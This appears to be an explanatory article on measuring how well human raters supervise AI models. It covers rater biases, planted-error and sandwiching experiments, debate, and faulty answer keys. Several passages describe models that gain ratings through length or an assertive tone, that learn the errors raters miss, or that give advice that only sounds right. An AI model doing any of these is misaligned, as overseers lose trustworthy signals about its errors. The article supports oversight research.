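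For side-by-side comparisons, d′ = √2 · z(p), where p is the share of pairs in which raters pick the sound answer. This gives a d′ of about 0.04 for the crowd and 1.25 for the experts. The conversion is rough because each Elo rating draws on comparisons with all the other kinds of answer, and a tie counts as half a win. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs and spent about two minutes on each. Crowd workers could submit a choice after 20 seconds, so the experts may have done better partly because they took more care.

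Length affected the crowd's ratings more than accuracy did. When raters gave a single overall verdict, cutting a correct answer from about 100 words to 50 lowered its crowd rating by 121 points, from 1091 to 970. Adding several major errors to the full-length answer lowered its rating by 66 points, to 1025. The crowd therefore rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while the experts rated the short correct ones higher, 1029 to 892. A model that learns from such ratings can offset the points it loses for errors by writing longer answers, although preferring a longer answer isn't always a mistake, since it may contain more useful detail.

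To test tone, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave several models a hidden instruction to respond either authoritatively and persuasively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously and uncertainly, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Another pair of instructions asked for simple or complex language. The models summarized news articles, described products and answered "how to" questions. Separate groups of crowd workers scored the overall quality of 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and rated how assertive and complex they sounded.

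Such instructions can change both how a model sounds and how many errors it makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They call their labels a useful estimate but not strictly unbiased, because they knew what the study was about.

Crowd workers underreported factual errors and inconsistencies (places where a response misrepresents information from the request). They did this more when the response was assertive and less when it was cautious. Tone had no significant effect on how many contradictions, irrelevant passages or formatting errors they reported.

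A larger shortfall doesn't by itself show that tone affected the raters. If a share e of outputs contains an error, raters will flag a share F + e(H − F), so when e rises, they miss more errors even if H and F stay the same. It is harder to explain in this way why the cautious tone lowered the researchers' estimate of the factual error rate but raised the crowd's. With constant H and F, and H above F, the crowd's estimate should have fallen too. Unless these shifts are sampling noise, the tone must have changed how people judged the text, though we can't tell from the totals whether they caught more real errors or reported more that weren't there.

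Overall quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68). A more confident tone may be justified in better answers, so this doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the scores. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. They call this preliminary evidence about RLHF, and the models differed in many other ways.

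Inattention doesn't explain the missed errors. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers sometimes showed raters a response to a different prompt, and raters scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these responses as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other judgments.

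The models in both studies are long out of date, so the size of these effects may differ for current outputs and raters. Two 2026 papers address the more basic question of whether raters have stable preferences at all.

### Raters who contradict themselves

In *choice blindness*, people fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with the option they rejected. Psychologists first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in preference labelling. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

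In one case, a participant preferred a response that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because participants had already made their choices before the swap, and ordinary labelling software doesn't replace them. The page also showed only one response, so reporting a swap required remembering the original choice and being willing to object. Nine participants who reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment is better evidence that a rater's written reasons can sound convincing even when they defend a choice the rater never made. An evaluator should therefore check those reasons against the output.

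Wu also trained reward models on preference data after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16% of labels for one model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses. Modest damage was hard to detect with the usual check, how often the reward model ranks a pair correctly, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed. Errors on close calls did much more harm than errors on easy pairs. Wu chose how many labels to reverse, so these results don't show how many bad labels human raters produce.

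Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one annotator had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, the researchers compared three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, which amounts to a style test with content held roughly constant. In 16.7% of 281 cases, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently.

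These contradictions may not cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The remaining annotators' consistency doesn't show that they were right. Someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, and the 18.6% is best judged against that baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators in this way would produce better reward models. Gold labels for the disputed prompts would help show whether filtering removes errors or only lenient opinions.

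### Planted flaws in summaries and programs

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used planted flaws to test whether critiques written by a model help people find errors. A labeler wrote a summary of one aspect of a long passage, then a second summary with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot. Other labelers listed every fault they could find, with no time limit, and some of them also saw eight critiques from a model. The person who had planted the flaw then checked whether the other labelers had found it.

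Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with the critiques. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about 2.5 times its own standard error. The unaided rate was low even though the labelers had as long as they wanted and were told to be thorough. However, they were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

Labelers found fault with 54% of the model's summaries when working alone and 78% with the model's criticisms to help them. The increase could have come from labelers accepting whatever criticisms the model made, but the planted flaws showed that they were also finding more real faults.

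Invalid critiques increased too. The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, but assisted labelers wrote more critiques. The number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the test to programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors planted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also tried to plant bugs that a model critic would miss at least once in three attempts. To check whether the edits were recognizable, the researchers trained classifiers to tell altered code from untouched code, and the small classifiers had difficulty doing so.

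Other contractors then reviewed the programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code and look things up. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained with RLHF to write critiques, still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors, and so did ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' misses mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

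The model critics also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include something false, so ranking critics only by how often they caught the planted bug would favor those that made the most claims. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims.

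The researchers also looked for errors nobody had planted, in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

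These percentages don't isolate the benefit of reading a critique. The 24% covers answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, which probably contained more errors than average. A persuasive but false critique could have lowered some ratings too. Still, many of the flagged answers were on topics other than code, and people confirmed hundreds of errors in data that had passed a first check.

### How test conditions affect the results

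Instructions can change a hit rate even when the reviewers and errors stay the same. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two AI models scientific manuscripts with 145 known errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the contents. People may also look harder when they suspect a test, which is a good reason to hide planted errors among ordinary work.

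Raters' earlier experience with a system may also affect how much they trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A planted-error test that starts with an obvious mistake may therefore make raters more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

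Experience helped those radiologists but didn't fully protect them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomized study of 20 radiology residents, also found that residents with more training were much less likely to follow misleading AI advice. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the study had so few residents.

Planted-error tests often make half of the items flawed, whereas real errors may be rare. If a share π of outputs is flawed, the share of rejections that are justified is

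πH/(πH + (1 − π)F)

A rater with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20% is right in 78% of rejections when half of the outputs are flawed, but in only 3% when 1% are flawed. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests language models on calculations in medical physics, makes the same point about its own results. If 1% of real calculations were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from seven of the models it tested would point to a real error. In theory, the share of flawed outputs doesn't affect d′, but people may become less watchful when they rarely find anything wrong.

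### Errors that training selects

A more serious problem is that planted errors may be much easier to spot than the errors a trained model still makes, because RLHF discourages the mistakes that raters catch. Evaluators also tend to plant mistakes that are easy to invent and describe.

Suppose a model makes two kinds of error, wrong dates and misquoted sources, and raters catch 80% of the wrong dates and 20% of the misquotations. If the two are equally common, raters catch 50% of the errors overall. After training, misquotations make up 90% of the model's errors, so raters catch only 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. An evaluator who still plants equal numbers of each error will measure 50%, even though raters now accept 74% of the model's wrong outputs.

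Correcting approval scores with the figure from planted errors would fail for the same reason as correcting them with error rates from a different model. If half of the trained model's outputs are correct and raters approve 80% of those, the corrected estimate would be 90% correct instead of 50%.

In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, planting out-of-bounds errors would have measured how well raters found a kind of error the model made less often after training.

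Planted errors that are too obvious have the same effect. In *MedPhysBench*, five recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found at least 96.7% of the planted errors with at most 4% false alarms, a d′ of about 3.6 or more. Most of the planted errors were large, so this result is weak evidence of how well the models would catch small ones.

Planted errors can also bias a test in the other direction, by being harder to catch than natural ones. Saunders and colleagues asked for flaws that were hard to detect, and McAleese and colleagues had contractors look for bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. McAleese and colleagues say that their planted bugs were harder for people to catch than their sample of natural ones, and more severe on average. But their natural sample came from answers in which a rater had already pointed out a clear problem, so it left out the errors that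 raters miss.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. Neither figure measures how model and human critiques would compare on errors that a rater had already missed, which matter most for judging RLHF.

The remedy is to add natural errors, made by the trained model and confirmed by experts. The evaluator draws outputs at random, including ones that raters approved, and has experts check them with enough time and suitable tools. Ordinary raters then judge the same outputs without seeing the experts' findings. The evaluator can then compare the share of confirmed errors that raters catch with the share of planted errors they catch. If raters catch 60% of the planted errors but 25% of the natural ones, the planted set is too easy.

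The evaluator needs to sample outputs at random, because checking only those that users complained about would miss the errors nobody noticed. The evaluator also needs a new sample after each round of training, since the new model may make different mistakes.

Planted errors remain useful alongside natural ones. The evaluator knows where they are and can show different raters the same answer with and without the flaw, or with the same flaw in a plain and an assertive tone. Planted errors also let the evaluator test whether raters catch dangerous errors that are too rare to appear in a random sample. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert errors that resemble a model's natural ones, which might reduce the mismatch between the two. Evaluators would still have to compare the results with natural errors to see whether this worked.

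## Sandwiching experiments: assisted non-experts checked by experts

Planted errors show how much raters miss, and model-written critiques helped labelers find more flaws in a study by Saunders and colleagues. But raters who find more flaws may still be too unreliable to supervise a model, so sandwiching experiments test whether help makes them reliable enough. With this help, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts check the result.

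### Three roles and two loops

Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021 as practice for a harder problem, supervising AI systems that outperform every human expert. Nobody could grade the supervision of such a system. Researchers can create a smaller version of the problem by choosing people who know less than an existing model and keeping those who know more out of the way until the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the procedure in detail and tested a simplified form of it. It has three roles:

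- The non-experts understand what the task asks for and try to do it well, but lack the skill or knowledge to do it reliably or to check the model's work.
- The model has most of the necessary skill and knowledge, but doesn't reliably apply it in the way the non-experts want.
- The experts can judge the work reliably, and they grade it once the non-experts have finished.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor could read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training would try to get sound advice from it. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that the model gives consistently and supports with plausible evidence. Doctors would then judge the advice.

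A sandwiching experiment runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts prompt, question or train the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts then compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method of supervision and run the inner loop again. They stop when they can say whether any method of that kind is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

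The non-experts must not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. If doctors corrected the model during training, good advice at the end would only show that doctors can train a model, which is already known. Withholding the doctors' verdict until the end also keeps it independent of the training signal, so if the model has learned to give advice that merely sounds right to the non-experts, that advice will fail the final check.

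The outer loop weakens this protection a little. Researchers who revise a method five times after seeing the doctors' grades may end up with one that suits those particular doctors and questions. They can guard against this by saving some questions for a final test. Bowman and colleagues want a method that works on the first attempt without expert feedback, because people would have to use it that way on a system that no expert can check.

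### Measuring how much of the gap closes

A simple measure compares the improvement with the room for improvement:

G = (assisted − unassisted)/(expert − unassisted)

Suppose non-experts answer 50% of questions correctly on their own and 65% with help, while experts answer 80%. The help closes 15 points of the 30-point gap, so G is 0.5. G is 0 if the help makes no difference and negative if it lowers their accuracy. It becomes unstable when experts are barely better than unassisted non-experts, because a point or two of sampling error then changes the ratio a lot.

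Assisted non-experts must also score higher than the model alone. If the model alone scores 70% on the same questions, the non-experts could have closed two-thirds of the gap by copying every answer, so their 65% means that their supervision made the results worse. Without this comparison, a method can get a high G simply because the model is good and people trust it, and that trust offers no protection when the model is wrong.

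### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues relaxed Cotra's proposal by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic assistant trained with RLHF, and it was far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which require specialist knowledge. QuALITY is the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the model received the whole story. The company Surge AI recruited five people for each task, and each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 alone.

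| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Share of the gap closed (G) | 55% | 63% |

The participants also passed the stricter test, beating the model by about 10 points on both tasks. Copying the model's best answers would have closed 26% of the gap on MMLU and 41% on QuALITY, less than the participants closed. With 100 questions, sampling error could account for a few of those 10 points but probably not all of them. Combining the participants' answers, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy to 78% on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY.

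The values of G are rough because neither expert figure was measured on experts. The 90% for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people without special expertise who had no time limit.

Participants described in their notes how they questioned the model. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it. On MMLU, some asked the model about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions, so that the model would not repeat an earlier mistake to stay consistent. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also found that it readily accepted their corrections, including wrong ones.

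Two features of the design make the results less impressive. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from the MMLU group, who had scored 84% without help, and one from the QuALITY group, who had scored 89%. This makes sense because people who outperform the model don't belong in the non-expert role, but the researchers acknowledge that it also makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help is useless. Participants also saw the right answer after each question. They probably didn't learn much from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable, which is the hardest part of Cotra's proposal.

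The participants' confidence suggests they would have decided badly. On MMLU, the group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions but was right on only 81% of those, so a supervisor who relied on that confidence would approve many wrong answers.

### Checking the model or deferring to it

People can use a model to outperform both the model and their own unassisted score without evaluating its answers. Suppose participants know the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guess on the rest, so they score 55% on their own. The model is right 66% of the time, whether or not the participants know the answer. If they answer what they know and copy the model on everything else, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.66, or about 80%. That is higher than the assisted participants scored on MMLU, and it involves no supervision of the model. The advantage over the model disappears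 once the model correctly answers every question the participants can.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed the 2022 conversations. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. An unpublished replication by the original researchers had the same pattern. This weakens the idea that cross-examination produced the gains, though it doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless, since people presumably ask more about hard questions. On QuALITY, where people can check the model by searching the story for a quotation, the number of messages made no difference.

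Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions on subjects chosen so that participants would know very little about them: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language with a strictly logical grammar. The model's own answer was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four questions. They gave an initial answer, chatted with an OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and answered again. (The paper names GPT-3.5 in some places and GPT-4 in others.) Their instructions included the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022, such as asking for specific facts and resetting the conversation. Half of the participants first read the model's argument for each of the two options.

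Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model alone scored significantly higher, at 75%. Each participant received one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 participants got that question right. The overall accuracy implies that participants also rejected about 100 of the 576 answers that the model had got right, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

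Even the 72 successes overstate the participants' skill. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer, having answered differently when the researchers first asked. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. If the model's errors had been consistent, participants would have had far fewer clues.

Reading arguments for both options had no significant effect on overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The arguments did improve accuracy on the questions that the model had answered wrongly. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs replication, but it is the most encouraging one in either study.

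The second study gave participants more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to test its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included questions about the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

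The list didn't help. People who had it scored 73% and people without it 74%, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the group with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and could choose when to stop researching.

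Recchia and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert to anything useful, so the list may have wasted time. It may also have distracted people from their own lines of inquiry, and the subjects may have been too technical to learn in 20 minutes.

Their main explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe information that fits what one already thinks. Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong and even with the bonus. An explanation of a wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks three statements and finds them true may trust the conclusion more, even though the mistake is in a fourth.

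Alternatively, web pages may be misleading on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, in which case research would lead people to the wrong answer whether or not they had seen GPT-4's. The researchers also recruited ten people who used a search engine but saw no AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Reading GPT-4's answer first may have moved the scores of both stronger and weaker participants towards GPT-4's own accuracy. Ten people who weren't randomly assigned are not enough to establish this, but adding a larger group of this kind to any sandwiching experiment would cost little.

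### Debate with human judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who can't work out the answer unaided decides between them. This is meant to make it harder for the judge to simply defer to an AI. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, since an opponent can point out a false claim's flaws. They test whether this holds on questions with known answers by counting how often the judge picks the right side.

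These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer (reviewed by Recchia and colleagues). In experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

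Assigning the adviser's side at random produces plenty of wrong claims, so the researchers can measure precisely how well judges resist them. But it makes consultancy look worse than it would be in ordinary use. For questions with two options, let p be the share of cases in which the adviser argues for the right answer. With t and f again the shares of right and wrong claims that the judge accepts, the judge's accuracy is

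pt + (1 − p)(1 − f)

A judge who accepts every answer scores exactly p, the share of the adviser's answers that are correct. That is 50% with a randomly assigned adviser, but 75% with a model that argues for its own answer and is right three times in four. A debate that led to 70% accuracy would be well above the first baseline but below the second. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, judges accepted about 82% of correct answers (t) and 63% of wrong ones (f), which gives 71% accuracy when p is 0.75. The same rates would give about 60% with a random adviser, although people who knew that the adviser was wrong half the time would presumably have trusted it less.

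Open consultancy, in which the model picks its own side, has proved hard to beat. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges instead of people and found no consistent advantage for debate in overall accuracy. Debate did help when the stronger model was wrong, as reading both arguments did for the human participants in the 2025 study. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model as the adviser in which such a method had outperformed open consultancy.

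Whether this counts against debate depends on the judge's purpose. Deferring to a model that is usually right is sensible if the aim is to get the most right answers. But if the aim is to catch the model's errors, for instance to produce a training signal that doesn't reward them, the judge's accuracy on the wrong answers matters more, and the evidence for hearing both sides is better there. Reporting t and f separately serves both purposes.

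Judges in these experiments also benefit from having no opinion on the question and not knowing which side the model prefers. They have neither advantage when a claim divides the public. Experiments on such claims need questions that the evidence has settled but the public still disputes, so that researchers know the correct answer and can see whether a debate moves people towards it or only strengthens the view they already held.

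### Interactive oversight of software specifications

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has people guide the model before it does the work, whereas the experiments above all ask people to judge a finished answer. The task is to write a product requirements document, which describes what a piece of software should do, for someone who wants a website but can't write such a document or judge a long draft of one.

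The system starts from a one-sentence request and breaks the project into a tree of smaller decisions, such as what the site should display and who may log in. At each branch, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system summarizes the answers, uses them to revise the rest of the tree, and moves to the next decision until none remain. A model then writes the document from the user's preferences.

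Zhou and colleagues present their study as a sandwiching experiment, but models filled nearly all the roles. A language model wrote the target documents about 37 real websites. DeepSeek-R1 played the user and could see the target document. A Qwen model graded each new document by counting how many of the target's individual requirements it met.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary chat | Decision tree |
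|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline 54% is the relative improvement over ordinary chat with Gemini, which did worse than asking no questions. The relative improvement over Gemini's coding tool is 19%. For Claude, the tree did only two percentage points better than the coding tool without any interaction.

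People had smaller roles. One hired non-expert used the system with GPT-5 on 10 cases, and the scores rose as the interaction went on. Human annotators checked the grading criteria and rejected 0.5% of them. Annotators also answered 272 of the system's questions in the user's place. They agreed with each other 72% of the time, and when they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 68% of the time, so the simulated user only roughly imitates a real one. Human judges scored some of the finished websites and preferred those built from the tree's documents. Claude Opus 4.5's scores showed the same preference, but it had also built the websites.

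A more important difference is that the simulated user has the answers in front of it and only needs to be asked the right questions, while a real customer may not know whether the site needs a feature, however well the system asks. In one of the real cases, the customer wanted a tool to monitor a website's speed and answered two of three questions in one round by accepting the system's recommendation, which left those decisions to the model. The resulting document scored zero on two of the target's requirements, a way for other programs to retrieve the data and a command-line tool.

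Zhou and colleagues also trained the questioning system by reinforcement learning. When the reward depended only on how rarely the simulated user answered "don't care", the average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. The two parts of the document used in training improved, while two of the other three got slightly worse. Adding a reward for matching the target raised the average to 55.9%. But that reward gives the model the expert's verdict during training, which is not allowed in sandwiching, so the smaller gain is the relevant one for supervision by non-experts.

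### Tasks that still fit between non-experts and experts

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, because answer keys are inexpensive and avoid disagreements between graders. But including the right answer in a list of options already helps participants. Someone seeking medical advice has no such list, and the worst error in the model's reply may be an omission. An answer key also covers only the final choice, so a participant who picks the right option for a bad reason gets full credit. Grading open-ended work requires a panel of experts. If they judge by different criteria from the non-experts, as the specialists in supportive conversation did, part of the gap between the two groups is a difference of opinion that help should not close.

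Experiments that hide a text from the non-experts avoid the cost of an expert panel, since anyone who reads the whole text can act as the expert. They are less realistic, though, because people who haven't read a story can still understand a passage from it, and one genuine quotation may be enough to answer the question. In a field like contract law, a non-expert may read the decisive clause and not see why it matters. Combining several participants' answers closed 83% of the gap on QuALITY but 50% on MMLU, which fits this distinction, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

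The design also needs experts who are still better than the model, which by 2026 rules out many of the older tasks. The leading models now do about as well on MMLU as the experts in the 2022 estimate, so a non-expert can reach expert accuracy by copying the model's answers. In medical physics, the newest models in *MedPhysBench* found nearly all the planted errors, which leaves an assisted non-expert little to add. Hiding the text in QuALITY doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the non-expert weaker without making a careful reader any better than a model that has the same story.

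An expert can sometimes judge work better than the model without being better at the task. In the 2024 machine-translation campaigns, human translations no longer ranked first, but professional translators could still mark errors in the machine translations. Experts who have more time, or who see results that arrived after the non-experts finished, can stay ahead of models for longer than experts who answer from memory. In the study by Si and colleagues, three months of experiments gave the reviewers information about each research idea that no model had when it proposed the idea.

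Researchers can also use an older model, as Recchia and colleagues did with GPT-4, so that the experts still know more than the model. A method that fails with a weak model is unlikely to work with a strong one. Success with a weak model is less informative, because many participants in 2025 succeeded by noticing that the model contradicted itself, and a newer model may do that less often without being right more often on the questions that matter.

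The software specifications leave room for improvement even with recent models, since the best documents met only two-thirds of the requirements. Much of that shortfall, though, comes from details that only the customer knew and hadn't yet told the model, so more technical skill wouldn't have supplied them. Such tasks can test whether a system asks good questions, but testing whether people can catch a mistake they don't understand still requires a subject that some human specialist knows better than the model.

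## Errors in answer keys and expert verdicts

Every design described so far treats some answer or verdict as true, but gold labels come from people or from programs people wrote. An answer key can list the wrong option, a test suite can reject a program that works, and experts can turn down work they would have accepted on another day. As models improve, errors in the key account for a growing share of the models' apparent mistakes.

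### How a wrong key changes a score

Take a test with two possible answers to each question, and suppose the key is wrong on a random share e of the questions. A model that is right on a share c gets credit when it and the key are both right, and also when they are both wrong. Its observed score is

c(1 − e) + (1 − c)e

With c = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this comes to 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%. The model loses 4.5 points for right answers where the key is wrong and gains half a point for wrong answers that match a wrong key. A perfect model would score 95%.

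Random errors multiply the gap between any two models' scores by 1 − 2e, but on average they don't change the order. With 5% errors, a 10-point lead looks like a 9-point lead. When the answer is a long number rather than a choice between two options, a wrong answer will almost never match a wrong key, so the score is about c(1 − e).

Random errors do more harm when an evaluator uses the key to study raters. In the example above, the key marks 14% of the model's answers as wrong, but about a third of those are actually right. Suppose raters accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. They will accept 49% of the answers that the key marks as wrong, so the evaluator will measure a false positive rate of 49% instead of 30%. If the model had been right only half the time, the measured rate would have been 33% with the same raters and key. Comparing the two figures would suggest that the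 model's errors had become more persuasive, even though the raters and the errors were the same. This can't explain the results of Wen and colleagues, whose models hardly changed in correctness, but it could mislead anyone who repeats their experiment on a model that improves.

A question can also be faulty when its answer key is correct. In the QuALITY experiment, the shortened stories often left out the evidence for the answer.

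### Errors that favour one model

Errors that affect some models more than others can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 80% of a set of programming problems and model B solves 76%. On a quarter of the problems, the tests call a function by a particular name that the problem doesn't mention. Model B's training data included the original code, and B always uses the expected name, while A uses it half the time. B still scores 76%, but A's score falls to 80% × (0.75 + 0.125), or 70%. Adding more problems of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

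A small correction to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, shows that an error can affect models' scores unevenly. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains the collection, records the correction on its page for the original version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In January 2026, it found faults in two problems from Tier 4, the hardest group. The grading program for one problem was faulty, and regrading old answers showed that only versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it. Epoch corrected the wording of the other problem and retested it on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about 2 points.

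OpenAI, which makes those models, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so such a correction invites suspicion of favouritism. But it also has a simple, innocent explanation. An error in a problem that only the strongest models can solve lowers only those models' scores, so key errors on the hardest questions tend to hide the lead of whichever model is ahead.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

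SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, and writes a patch, a set of code changes meant to resolve the issue. The patch passes if the changed code passes the benchmark's tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch before deciding whether to merge it into the official version.

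The research organization METR compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

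The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch, although AI-written code often has recognizable patterns. The main analysis used 265 patches that had passed the tests and counted patches that had failed them as rejected.

To measure how often maintainers reject good work, METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

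Before the adjustment, the share of patches that maintainers would merge averaged 34.9 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would merge about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By the adjusted figure, about 42% of passing patches would still fail review, slightly less than the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

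The human baseline keeps the evaluator from blaming the models for all of the maintainers' strictness, but it is imprecise. The 68% rate is based on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals do not include. A raw score of 34% would be adjusted to 62% if the true rate were 55%, and to 42% if it were 81%.

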